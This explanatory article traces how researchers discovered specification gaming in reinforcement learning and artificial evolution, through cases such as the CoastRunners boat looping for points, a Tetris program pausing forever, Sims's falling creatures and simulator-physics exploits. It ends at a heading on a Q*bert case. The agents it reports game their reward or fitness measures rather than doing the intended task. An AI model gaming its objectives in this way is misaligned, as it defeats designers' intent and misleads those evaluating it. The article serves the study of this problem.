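# How Specification Gaming Was Discovered in Classical Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Evolution

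## What specification gaming is, and what it means to discover it

In artificial intelligence research, specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the task's designers wanted. The classic cases come from two kinds of system that improve by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In artificial evolution, a computer breeds a population of candidates and keeps the best. Many of the cases are well known as anecdotes, but how researchers discovered them is less well known, partly because they seldom wrote it down.

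### How a score shapes behaviour

The idea for reinforcement learning came from animals. As a student in the 1970s, Richard Sutton read about machine intelligence and found mostly work on pattern recognition. Animals, by contrast, "do things to get rewards", he recalled in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into a theory in a series of papers from the 1980s on. ACM (2024), the computing society, gave them its Turing Award for this work.

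The learning program, or agent, acts in an environment, which may be a video game or a simulated room. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The designers write the reward function, the rule that produces this number. The rewards from one run add up to a total, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. (Many algorithms count later rewards for a little less.) At first the agent acts more or less at random. After each batch of runs, the algorithm slightly changes the agent's internal settings so that actions that came before high totals become more likely, and the process repeats, often for millions of steps. This pushes up the average of R. The algorithm can't take into account anything the designers care about that doesn't affect R.

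Artificial evolution reaches high scores without training any single candidate. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe it as copying, variation and selection inside a computer, and give the example of a legged robot that has to learn a stable gait. The experimenter writes a fitness function, which scores each candidate, in this case by how far the robot walks before it falls. The computer tests a population of controllers, most of which do badly, copies the ones that got farthest, makes small random changes to the copies and tests those in turn. After enough generations, the robots may walk well, or they may have some other way of ending up far from the start when the measurement stops.

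### Satisfying the letter of the task

Suppose parents want their son to eat his vegetables, and promise him pudding whenever his plate is empty. The boy feeds the vegetables to the dog, which meets the condition for pudding without him eating any vegetables. In the field's vocabulary, the empty plate is the specification, and feeding the dog is the exploit, the particular loophole that earns the reward. An exploit doesn't require any intention to cheat. A toddler who accidentally drops peas on the floor and gets pudding may well drop more the next day, and this is closer to how the systems in the classic cases found their exploits.

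In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the definition that most later writers use, and illustrated it with a robot arm and two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one, but they based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face and was easier than lifting the block and placing it precisely. A better specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but such conditions are easy to forget because no person would think of violating them.

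Designers can measure the gap by keeping a second score, a true objective, that reflects what they wanted and is not used in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) did this in a set of small test environments, each with a performance function hidden from the agent. An agent that games its specification gets a high reward but a poor hidden score. If an experiment has no second score, someone has to judge whether the agent did what the designers wanted.

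People can disagree about that judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the flipped block at one end to the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 at the other, and concede that they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones. In one story that Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolutionary algorithm searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait at every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait was possible if the feet never touched the ground, but the algorithm found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution. That seems right because the team wanted as many different gaits as possible, though the same gait would be an exploit if the robot had a camera on its back.

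"Reward hacking" means nearly the same thing as specification gaming, though usage varies. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work by AI agents, defines reward hacking as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work, and records "ambiguous specification gaming" separately.

### First signal, confirmation, diagnosis

Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, warned beginners that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently". The program runs, and the only symptom is that the agent never learns the task. Specification gaming lacks even that symptom, because the score goes up. To discover it, someone has to suspect a result that looks like success, or at least look at something other than the score.

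Thomas Kuhn held that discovering something requires finding both that it exists and what it is. Schindler explains in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* why the second can come long after the first. Researchers recognise a new thing at once if a theory has predicted it, but if nothing has prepared them, the discovery is an extended episode that starts with an anomaly. For example, Joseph Priestley produced oxygen in 1774 but mistook it for nitrous oxide, and Wilhelm Roentgen noticed a screen glowing when it should not have, then had to work out the cause.

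Most exploits are unprepared discoveries, but describing how they were found requires one more distinction than Kuhn's. A strange result from a learning system may be a logging fault or a brilliant solution, so the person who notices it has to find out whether the system is doing the intended task before explaining the result. The *first signal* is the observation that first made someone suspect a problem, the *confirmation* is the observation that showed the system was not doing the intended task, and the *diagnosis* is the explanation of which loophole or bug it was using.

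The first signal of specification gaming, its confirmation and its diagnosis can come from very different sources, as an invented example shows. A team trains a simulated cart to carry parcels from shelves into a loading bay, and the reward function gives one point whenever a parcel crosses the line at the entrance. The first signal is a log entry of 900 points for a run with only 40 parcels. This could be a logging error, so an engineer plays the video of the run and sees 39 parcels still on their shelves and the cart at the entrance, pressing one parcel against the door frame. The video confirms that the cart isn't doing its job, but it doesn't explain the points, because nothing in it moves. The engineer finds the diagnosis in a table of the parcel's coordinates at every step of the simulation. The parcel is trembling across the line by a fraction of a millimetre, because the simulator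 keeps pushing the overlapping parcel and door frame apart while the cart keeps pushing them together, and every inward tremble counts as a delivery.

With small changes to the story, the discovery would have gone differently. If a colleague had walked past the monitor first, the video would have been both the first sign of a problem and the confirmation of it. If the tremble had been slower and had earned 38 points instead of 900, the log would have looked like ordinary success, and perhaps nobody would have played the video.

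In real cases, too, noticing a suspicious signal is separate from confirming an exploit. Lehman and colleagues report a false alarm that occurred when Babak Hodjat was testing a system on a standard logic problem, in which a solution must forward the right one of several input signals. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected an exploit and ran one solution on every possible input, expecting to find a bug in the scoring. Every answer was correct, which refuted a reasonable suspicion. The solutions worked partly because of the order in which the software evaluated the rules. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were working with a simulated robot arm when evolution suddenly took five times as long as before to solve a familiar task. They watched the arm and saw that its main motor was dead, and that it was reaching its targets by whipping its elbow round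 so that inertia turned the whole robot. Because the arm did reach the targets, this was an ingenious way around a bug and not quite a case of gaming, but researchers found several genuine cases in the same way, by looking at the behaviour after noticing a puzzling number.

### What a viewer could have seen

Exploits have a reputation for being funny to watch, which might suggest that people find them by watching. Testing that idea requires a fairly strict definition of "visually obvious". A failure is visually obvious if someone who knows the task can recognise it as a failure from an ordinary video or picture alone, without scores, code or instruments. The viewer can know that parcels belong in the loading bay, for example, but cannot consult the log or see contact forces overlaid on the video. A graph of reward over time does not count as a picture here.

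In the parcel case, whether the discovery was visually obvious depends on the step. The first signal was not visual. The confirmation was, because anyone could see the full shelves and the motionless cart. The diagnosis was impossible to see, however closely one watched, because the movement was smaller than a pixel. Calling the whole case "visually obvious" would therefore be wrong about two of the three steps, and a tally of such verdicts would mean very little. For the first signal, the question is whether an ordinary video would make an unsuspecting viewer suspicious; for the confirmation, whether it would settle the matter; and for the diagnosis, whether it would reveal the loophole.

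Even when an exploit was visible on screen, the researchers may not have discovered it by watching. Achiam advises reading out the statistics of the rewards at every iteration and watching videos of the agent "every now and then", which gives some idea of how researchers work. People who work this way will probably notice many exploits first in the statistics, including exploits that would have been obvious on video. Lehman and colleagues urge practitioners to look at their simulated solutions regularly, which suggests that not everyone does.

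Hindsight makes the judgement harder. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, and ask readers to be lenient with the original experimenters. Video clips of specification gaming raise the same problem, because nearly everyone now sees them with a caption that names the trick, and it takes some effort to imagine watching them without it.

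### Where the cases come from

Most of the well-known cases have passed through one or both of two collections, which hold only what someone noticed and thought worth retelling.

Lehman and colleagues assembled their collection from within the field of digital evolution, where such stories had circulated for years by word of mouth, at conferences and as comic relief in talks. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists for anecdotes about surprises in general, not just specification gaming, then chose the best of over 90 submissions. The first version, from 2018, presents 27 anecdotes, and a later version has 32. Lehman and colleagues (2020) published the final text in the journal *Artificial Life*. Most of the gaming is in two of the paper's four groups, one on fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing and the other on bugs in software or hardware that evolution exploited.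 The remaining two groups cover parallels with biology and legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected.

Because the contributors were telling their own stories, some described how they first noticed the problem. Of the twenty or so stories in the two groups on fitness functions and bugs, about a third include what first looked wrong. The others go straight from what the researchers hoped for to the exploit and then the repair. For example, in the video game NERO, players train robots that evolve as the game goes on. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls. The developers traced it to a little-known bug in the game engine and fixed it. The anecdote omits who first saw a robot on a wall and whether a score had puzzled anyone before that. We can infer that it was probably someone watching the screen.

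Lehman and colleagues also explain that the original papers are often no better, because authors by convention report only their final, successful experiments, and reviewers tend to penalize those who report more. An exploit that delayed a team by two weeks may appear in print only as an extra term in the fitness function.

The other collection is a public spreadsheet. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, posted it in April 2018 with about 30 examples, most of them gathered from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, including the Lehman collection. Anyone could propose more through an online form. Krakovna decided which were clear hacks and which were merely poor or surprising solutions, and shortened the descriptions. By April 2020 the list had around 60 examples. It has been influential despite its small size. *The State of Reward Hacking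 in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still begins its history of the subject with cases that DeepMind's researchers had publicised.

A copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* saved in April 2024 has 62 entries. Its columns give a title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source and the person who contributed the case. There is no column for how anyone found the exploit, and the descriptions, mostly a sentence or two long, rarely include this. One exception is the entry on an agent trained inside a learned imitation of a video game, which quotes the researchers: "We noticed that our agent discovered an adversarial policy". We can't tell from the quote what led them to notice it. Of the 62 entries, 28 have something in the video or image column, but a clip of an exploit isn't evidence that anyone found it by watching.

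The shortened spreadsheet entries also omit clues about how cases were discovered that the earlier collection had kept. In 1997, in a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many of its games by opening with a move at an extremely distant square. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their boards, ran out of memory and crashed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the wins came first and the reason emerged afterwards. The spreadsheet entry mentions the distant moves and the crashes but not the wins. Fourteen of the spreadsheet's 62 entries credit Lehman and colleagues as their source or as the place where the contributor found them, so when the two collections agree about a case, their agreement often rests on a single account.

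## The CoastRunners boat that scored well without finishing the race

CoastRunners is a browser game about motorboat racing, in which players usually try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on the game. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it drove in a large circle and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported the case that December in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), with a screen recording that has become a standard illustration of specification gaming.

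### A score that looked like success

The agent played through Universe, OpenAI's software for training and testing agents on existing games. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said that Universe worked through the pixels in a web browser, which gave agents access to thousands of games. OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games because the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a boat raced.

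The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress round the course. People who are trying to race hit targets on the way, so a good race probably brings them a good score. But in the lagoon, a boat that times its circle well can score without racing, by hitting the same targets indefinitely. According to Amodei, the targets also gave the boat a burst of speed.

The points were built into the game, not added by OpenAI, and Amodei stressed to Wiblin that the researchers couldn't change them. Krakovna and colleagues later called the points a shaping reward, though that term usually means an extra reward that designers add for steps on the way to a goal. The researchers mistakenly took the score as a measure of racing, and a closer look at the scoring rule might not have prevented the error. Amodei concluded that you can look at a reward, think you know what it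 means, and get behaviour you would never have expected.

In a table of benchmark results, this agent would have looked like a success. A score 20 percent above the human average wouldn't have seemed odd, because by 2015 one learning system could play 60 Atari games, most of them "impossibly well", according to *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). The one clue in the score was that, according to OpenAI, it was higher than a boat can get by completing the course in the normal way. Anyone who knew that maximum would have realised that the agent was doing something else, but a comparison with human players doesn't show it. A count of finished races would have been a much clearer warning, but Clark and Amodei don't mention keeping one, and a team that trusts the score to measure racing performance has little reason to do so.

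### Who noticed the boat

Clark and Amodei didn't report who first noticed the circling, or how. In his interview with Wiblin seven months later, Amodei explained the rules of the game and then the exploit, without saying how it was found. That August, Metz (2017) described Amodei showing the agent in the *New York Times* article *Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves*, but OpenAI had already published the exploit by then, so the demonstration isn't evidence of how anyone discovered it.

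The best clue to who discovered the boat's behavior came nine years later, in Clark's (2025) speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark recalled that Amodei, "at the time he found this behavior", said he loved the boat because it explained the safety problem. If Clark remembers correctly, Amodei made the discovery. Clark does misremember the video a little. He describes a boat bouncing off walls to get back to a single high-score barrel in the centre of the course, while the original report describes three targets in a lagoon. But who found the behavior is probably easier to remember than these details.

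Clark doesn't say what Amodei was looking at, but it was probably the screen. The score gave him no reason for suspicion, and because Universe agents played from pixels, there was a picture of the game to watch whenever one was running. Amodei was also already looking for this kind of misbehavior. He told Wiblin that Universe had excited him as a test bed for safety research, because one could train an agent on one racing game and see how it misbehaved in another. Earlier in 2016 he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses faulty objectives at length. In Kuhn's terms he was unusually well prepared, and would have known almost at once what he had found.

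All of this is inference. Researchers might have first noticed the problem without watching the boat, for example because a run went on far too long. The role of video in confirming the problem is more certain, since a few seconds are enough to see that the boat isn't racing. Video also shows most of the cause. The targets disappear when the boat hits them and then come back, so a viewer who knows that targets are worth points can work out why the boat doesn't finish.

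### A program that paused Tetris

We know much more about who observed the Tetris case. Tom Murphy wrote a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console, and described it in a paper for a humorous conference, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013). The program is real, though it uses search rather than reinforcement learning. It uses a short recording of Murphy playing to find values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tend to go up. It also looks for ordered lists of values, so that going from World 1-4 to World 2-1 in Super Mario Bros. counts as an increase even though the second number falls. It treats these increases as winning. It then tries many sequences of button presses in an emulator, a software copy of the console, and picks those that raise the values most. It doesn't use the picture or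 the sound.

The program was terrible at Tetris. It cleared no lines and stacked the pieces worse than random play would. Murphy thought this might be because each placed piece earns a few points. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program pressed pause and never resumed.

Murphy watched films of his program's play, and he stopped a run of another game, Bubble Bobble, partly because it was getting "pretty pausey". The first sign of the problem in Tetris was almost certainly visual too, and a viewer could confirm it by waiting long enough to see that the game wasn't going to resume. (In Bubble Bobble the program once paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, and then came back and killed three monsters, which looks more like good tactics.) Tetris's own score would also have raised doubts, since no lines were cleared. The films couldn't show how a pause affected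 the program's internal measure of winning. Murphy suggested that pausing Bubble Bobble counted as modest progress by that measure because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept advancing. He didn't extend this explanation to Tetris, but the values that the program had learned to maximise there included what seemed to be frame counters. If those ran on during a pause, the measure would have rewarded staying paused for a second reason besides avoiding defeat.

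Murphy also had a bug of his own that watching didn't reveal. His program gave each candidate measure of winning a weight, which should have been

weight = V(end) − V(start),

where V is how high the measure stands, on a scale from 0 to 1, at that point in the recording. The code in effect set V(start) to zero, so measures that began high got credit for a rise that never happened. Murphy had spent a long time adjusting the search procedure instead. He found the error only when he was describing the code for his paper, and correcting it made the play dramatically better.

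### The flipped block and the surfing seekers

The robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it comes from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues on teaching such arms to handle objects. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face while it wasn't touching the block. That face is about one block's height above the table whether the red block sits on a blue block of the same size or lies upside down on the table. A flip could therefore earn nearly the same reward as a proper stack, and a good score would have raised no doubt. Anyone looking at the table would have seen that nothing was on top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues show the flip in an animation but don't say how anyone first noticed it, so it is only a plausible guess that someone saw it by watching the arm.

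In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents against each other. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers discovered they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it.

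The scores are even less useful here than in CoastRunners. One team's gain is the other's loss, so the seekers' reward might rise because they search better, because the hiders hide worse or because of a flaw in the simulated physics. The surfing is easy to spot on video, since people don't move boxes that way. But it is less obviously a failure than the boat's circling because the seekers still find the hiders, so a viewer would have to decide whether the designers minded. As with the Lego block, we can only guess how the researchers first noticed the trick.

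### The bicycle that went in circles

In the oldest of these cases, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

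Slides from a 2016 course at the University of Toronto quote the researchers' account and work through a simplified version. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A lap with two steps towards the goal and two steps away is worth 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2 points, and the agent can repeat it forever. The remedy is to give every position s a value Φ(s), called a potential, and make the extra reward for a move the difference Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). Steps away from the goal then lose an extra 3, the extras cancel over any closed loop, and the same lap loses 4 points.

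Randløv and Alstrøm correctly identified the fault, writing that their reward function rewarded circling. They don't explain in the quoted passage how they first noticed the circling, but they most likely saw it on a map of the route. Randløv (1998) printed drawings of the bicycle's path from above in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article about the earlier stage of the work, when the agent only had to stay upright. One drawing covers the first 151 attempts, the longest of which was 7 metres, and another shows later rides of 30 to 40 metres. If they routinely drew such maps, they would have seen circles as soon as there were any, and could have read the radius from the drawing.

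Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, gave Wiblin and Harris a more colourful version, in which the researchers came back after a long weekend and found the program riding in circles as fast as it could. This is weak evidence for how the discovery happened, because Christian was speaking more than twenty years later and the passage quoted in the Toronto slides doesn't mention the long weekend. If accurate, it would show when the researchers first noticed the behaviour, a detail that is usually missing.

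The circling agent collected reward throughout, so a rising total score could have been mistaken for learning, even though a count of its arrivals at the goal would have been zero.

### Why these failures suit the eye

In most of these tasks, a simple count of races finished, lines cleared or arrivals at the goal would have exposed the problem without any pictures. But someone has to choose what to count in advance, and the people who chose the reward had already picked the number they thought mattered. A person watching the screen could notice the problem without choosing a measure first. OpenAI similarly suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

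Watching reveals these failures so well partly because the goals are familiar. Nearly everyone knows what a boat race is for and what it means to put one block on another, but few people could tell from a film whether an aircraft brake was a good one. The failures also fit into a short clip. The boat keeps repeating its circle, so almost any few seconds will show the problem, and a robot arm flips a block in one movement. The Tetris failure takes slightly longer to recognize, because an endless pause at first looks like any other.

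The failure also has to be visible from where the camera is. From just behind the back wheel, the Danish bicycle would have looked like a success, because an agent that had once fallen over within a few metres was now riding smoothly through a long, gentle bend. Each circle had a radius of 20 to 50 metres, so it was about 125 to 315 metres around, and a viewer without landmarks might not have noticed that the bend never ended. A view from above, with the start and goal marked, would have clearly shown the agent circling instead of reaching the goal.

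## Simulated creatures that fell, twitched and flew

Researchers who evolve simulated bodies usually have a good view of them, because a simulator can draw them from any side. The best-known creatures appear in Karl Sims's four-minute video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994). They are made of a few jointed blocks, and they swim, crawl, jump, follow a light or fight over a green cube.

Evolution, rather than Sims, produced the creatures' bodies and movements, along with each creature's "brain", a small network of simple computing units that turned sensor signals into forces at the joints. A typical population had 300 creatures. The computer tested each one for about ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth and replaced the rest with altered copies and crosses of the survivors. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

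### Tall bodies that fell over

On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed during the ten seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but according to Lehman and colleagues, Sims among them, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

Taller bodies scored higher because their centres moved farther when they fell. When a uniform tower 2 metres tall topples without slipping, its centre ends up about 1 metre from where it began. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of 0.1 metres per second without any muscles, and a tower twice as tall averages twice that speed. Early in a run, most competitors are random bodies that hardly move, so a tower can easily win by falling over.

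Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the test began. The program ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, then started measuring speed. In the contests over the cube, a tall creature could win by toppling onto it, so Sims started each contestant behind a slanting plane that forced taller creatures to start further back. A few contestants still reached the cube by falling forward with their arms out, and Sims listed this among the successful methods.

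Nobody recorded how Sims first noticed the falling, but he probably saw it himself, because he ran many separate evolutions and inspected the most successful creatures from each. He couldn't have watched every test, since 300 creatures over 100 generations means up to 30,000 tests, or more than 80 hours of simulated time. But a creature that has found an exploit is likely to be among the winners, so inspecting only those is a good way to catch one. Sims also kept some of the footage, and the video's web page points to a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers" that shows unexpected ways of cheating. The falling towers are easy to recognize on video, because a viewer can see that the creature isn't walking, and anyone who knows that speed counts can see why it scores.

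### Energy from bad arithmetic

The exploits in swimming and jumping were harder to explain because they depended on errors in the simulated physics. To simulate swimming, Sims turned gravity off and added water resistance. Some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies.

A simulator can't follow motion continuously. It works out the forces at one instant, uses them to move everything forward by a short time step, and repeats. Sims's simulator at first did this with the Euler method, the simplest rule available. With a time step of h seconds, the rule is:

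new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

Suppose a 1-kilogram body part is on a spring that pulls it back with a force of 1 newton for every metre of stretch. The part starts at rest, 1 metre from its resting position. Its total energy, from the stretched spring and the motion together, is 0.5 joules, and without friction it should stay at 0.5 joules forever. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the Euler method gives this instead:

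| Time (seconds) | Position (metres) | Velocity (metres per second) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.2 | 0.510 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | −0.299 | 0.515 |

In the first step, the part picks up speed but doesn't move. The spring stays as stretched as before and loses no energy, so the simulation has added the energy of the part's motion. The same kind of error occurs at every step, and the energy grows by 1 percent each time.

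For a spring of stiffness k and a part of mass m, each step of length h multiplies the energy by 1 + h²k/m, so a stiffer spring makes the error worse. With steps of a tenth of a second, a spring that adds 1 percent to the energy per step leaves the part with about 10 percent too much after one simulated second. A spring 25 times as stiff makes the part swing five times as fast and adds 25 percent per step, so after one second the part has more than nine times the energy it started with.

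Twitching worked better than slow paddling because rapid motion created energy from nothing, which the creature could use to push against the water. The small size of the twitching parts probably helped too. In Sims's published system, a joint's strength depended on the cross-section of the parts it connected, while a part's mass depended on its volume. Smaller parts were therefore strong for their weight and could change direction quickly.

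The jumping creatures exploited the code that detects and handles collisions. In reality, when two parts of one body collide, they push on each other equally and in opposite directions, so the collision can't lift the body as a whole. In Sims's simulator, a creature that brought the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way triggered an error that threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these jumpers to impossibly strong grasshoppers but don't explain what the error was. In other runs, creatures moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs, because the simulator didn't conserve momentum properly.

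Sims's published simulator used a more accurate integration method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size to match. It also went back and shortened a step if two parts had sunk too far into each other. These features look like repairs for the two exploits, though he didn't describe them that way. He warned that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, and called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

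Most viewers would be suspicious of a video of the grasshoppers, or of a block creature that shoots through the water while one small part trembles. But video couldn't have explained the twitching, because the extra energy came from the gap between one step of the calculation and the next. To find the cause, someone had to think about the method of integration.

### Rebuilding Sims's system

In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. They used a commercial physics engine, software that simulates bodies and forces, and found it surprisingly difficult even to reward creatures for moving forward.

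Taylor and Massey first scored creatures by how far their centre of mass moved during the test. Some swimmers gave one good push and then drifted to a halt. This beat nearly everything else in the early generations, and the population often got stuck there because no easy series of mutations led from one push to repeated strokes. Sims had given extra weight to speed near the end of the test, and Taylor and Massey found that this helped, but not reliably. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any real swimming. So the researchers tried other measures, such as the distance moved by the body part that moved least.

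A viewer can see these failures only by watching for long enough, because a one-push swimmer looks like a good one for the first second. Taylor and Massey point out that even a full test can mislead, because they could never be sure that a creature would behave the same way after the test ended. Longer tests gave more confidence but made every run slower.

Taylor and Massey dealt with errors in the physics differently. Some creatures moved so violently that the engine's numerical errors built up until the body exploded and its parts flew off in random directions. The engine issued warnings beforehand, so their program counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the test when there were too many. It also checked for impossibly high speeds. Taylor and Massey must have seen some explosions to be able to describe them, but afterwards the program could catch the rest with nobody watching.

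### Krčah's jumping creatures

Peter Krčah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, built on Sims's work using a different simulator. In 2008 he described creatures he had bred to jump as high as possible. His work is the most useful case here because the published account, in a paper he co-wrote with Lehman and colleagues, gives the order in which he made his observations.

In the first set of experiments, a creature's fitness was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that didn't move. If weight is evenly spread, a 15-centimetre creature's centre of gravity starts at 7.5 centimetres, so a 7-centimetre jump gives it a score of 14.5, while a motionless 30-centimetre tower scores 15.

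Krčah closed this loophole with a new fitness function that measured the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing because its bottom block did not rise, while a 7-centimetre jump still scored about 7 centimetres. The rule works as long as a creature cannot raise its bottom block high off the ground without lifting the rest of its body too.

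Krčah then ran a second set of experiments, and the results surprised him. Some of the creatures were extremely tall, and their measured jumps had improved nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. The foot had started as the lowest block, so the program recorded its height above the ground as the height of a jump.

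The error was to choose the block once and keep it. Write z_b(t) for the height of block b at time t, and let a be the block that is lowest at the start. Krčah's second fitness function was

F = max over t of z_a(t).

One alternative is to find the lowest block afresh at every moment:

F′ = max over t of [min over b of z_b(t)].

Under F′ the somersault earns very little, because the head is near the ground when the foot is high. Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part, which seems closer to F′. He also let walkers collapse before the test, which would probably have stopped the pole as well, since a pole lying flat can't fall.

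The first repair removed the reward for standing tall but opened the second loophole. A tall creature could still score well by turning over, because the foot of a toppling pole rises by roughly the pole's length. If the tenfold improvement was over the earlier jumps of 7 centimetres, the best somersaults scored nearly 70 centimetres, and the poles were probably about that long.

The first sign of the somersault was therefore an unusually high score, which stood out because Krčah had earlier results for comparison. The score didn't show that anything was wrong. Tall creatures might have been better jumpers, and a researcher would also hope to see a tenfold gain from an improved fitness function. Watching the video confirmed the failure and, because Krčah knew which block he was measuring, explained most of it. Anyone who had watched the video first would have spotted the failure without seeing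 a single score.

Lehman and colleagues don't say how Krčah noticed the tower in the first set of experiments. A video would have been enough to reveal it, as would measurements showing that the creature's centre of gravity never rose.

### Vibrating robots and climbable walls

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small, flexible cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its time step to each robot's body. It used smaller steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and larger steps for robots with few cells.

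Evolution shrank the robots to only a few cells, which made the simulator's time step large. A robot's bottom cells could then be above the ground at one step and well inside it at the next, without the simulator detecting a collision. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second, for example, travels 1 millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second, but 1 centimetre in a step of a hundredth. The simulator then corrected the impossible position by pushing the cell out. On real ground, a falling body loses speed as it presses into the surface, and gets back at most the energy it put in. The simulated cell lost no speed as it entered the ground, so the push gave it extra energy. Repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

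The published account of this case does not describe what first alerted the researchers. The vibration is easy to see in the sequence of frames that Lehman and colleagues print, but a video alone might not have convinced a viewer that anything was wrong. The robot does cross the ground, and a small soft robot that moves by shaking does not look as absurd as a falling tower. Seeing cells sink into the floor would help, if the picture were close enough. The simulator's code linked small bodies to a coarse time step, and Cheney's team made repairs there by raising the robots' minimum size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the time step was calculated.

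Anyone could recognise the wall-climbing robots in the video game NERO as a failure without specialist knowledge. The game encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to find a way round. A robot that climbed over a wall still reached the other side, so a measure of its progress might well have looked good. But NERO ran evolution fast enough for players to watch and intervene while the robots were learning. This supports the guess that someone discovered the behaviour by seeing a robot on a wall, although the bug that let it climb wasn't visible.

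### A normal curve and a flying robot

Researchers still run into these exploits. *EC surprising us again* (March 2026), a laboratory note from the University of Tsukuba, describes a recent one (EC is evolutionary computation). A student there planned to make the evolution of virtual soft robots more reliable with island models, which divide a population into partly separate groups. The supervisor first asked for a simpler exercise with a standard genetic algorithm, a common form of artificial evolution.

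The student finished the exercise and sent a graph of the best robot's fitness in each generation. The curve started low, climbed and levelled off, as the supervisor expected from a working algorithm. It had no tenfold jump like the one that surprised Krčah. But the supervisor knew that this problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. The video showed it flying away. Evolution had exploited a bug in the physics simulation, though the bug isn't identified in the note.

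The supervisor suspected a problem before the results showed any sign of one. The suspicion came from experience, and perhaps from reading, since the note recommends Lehman and colleagues' collection for more such cases. The video confirmed it at once, because it showed a robot that was supposed to move over the ground taking off. If the supervisor had known less about the problem, the student might have gone on to the island models with a broken simulator, and the graphs might have continued to look fine.

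The note criticises "Kaggle Science", its author's term for putting so much effort into raising one measure that a high score can mask a bad result. The name comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The author thinks cases like the flying robot are usually easy to find because virtual robots have "such good visualization", but warns that the same thing could happen in more complex and opaque problems.

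The failure does seem easy to recognise, but only if someone asks to see the robot. The supervisor received a graph with no mention of flying, so the student either hadn't watched the robot or hadn't realised that the flying mattered. With a more opaque problem, there might have been no video to ask for. The University of Tsukuba note advises researchers to find ways to visualise the results of optimisers and classifiers too, and to check that they make sense.

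## The Q*bert player that scored close to a million

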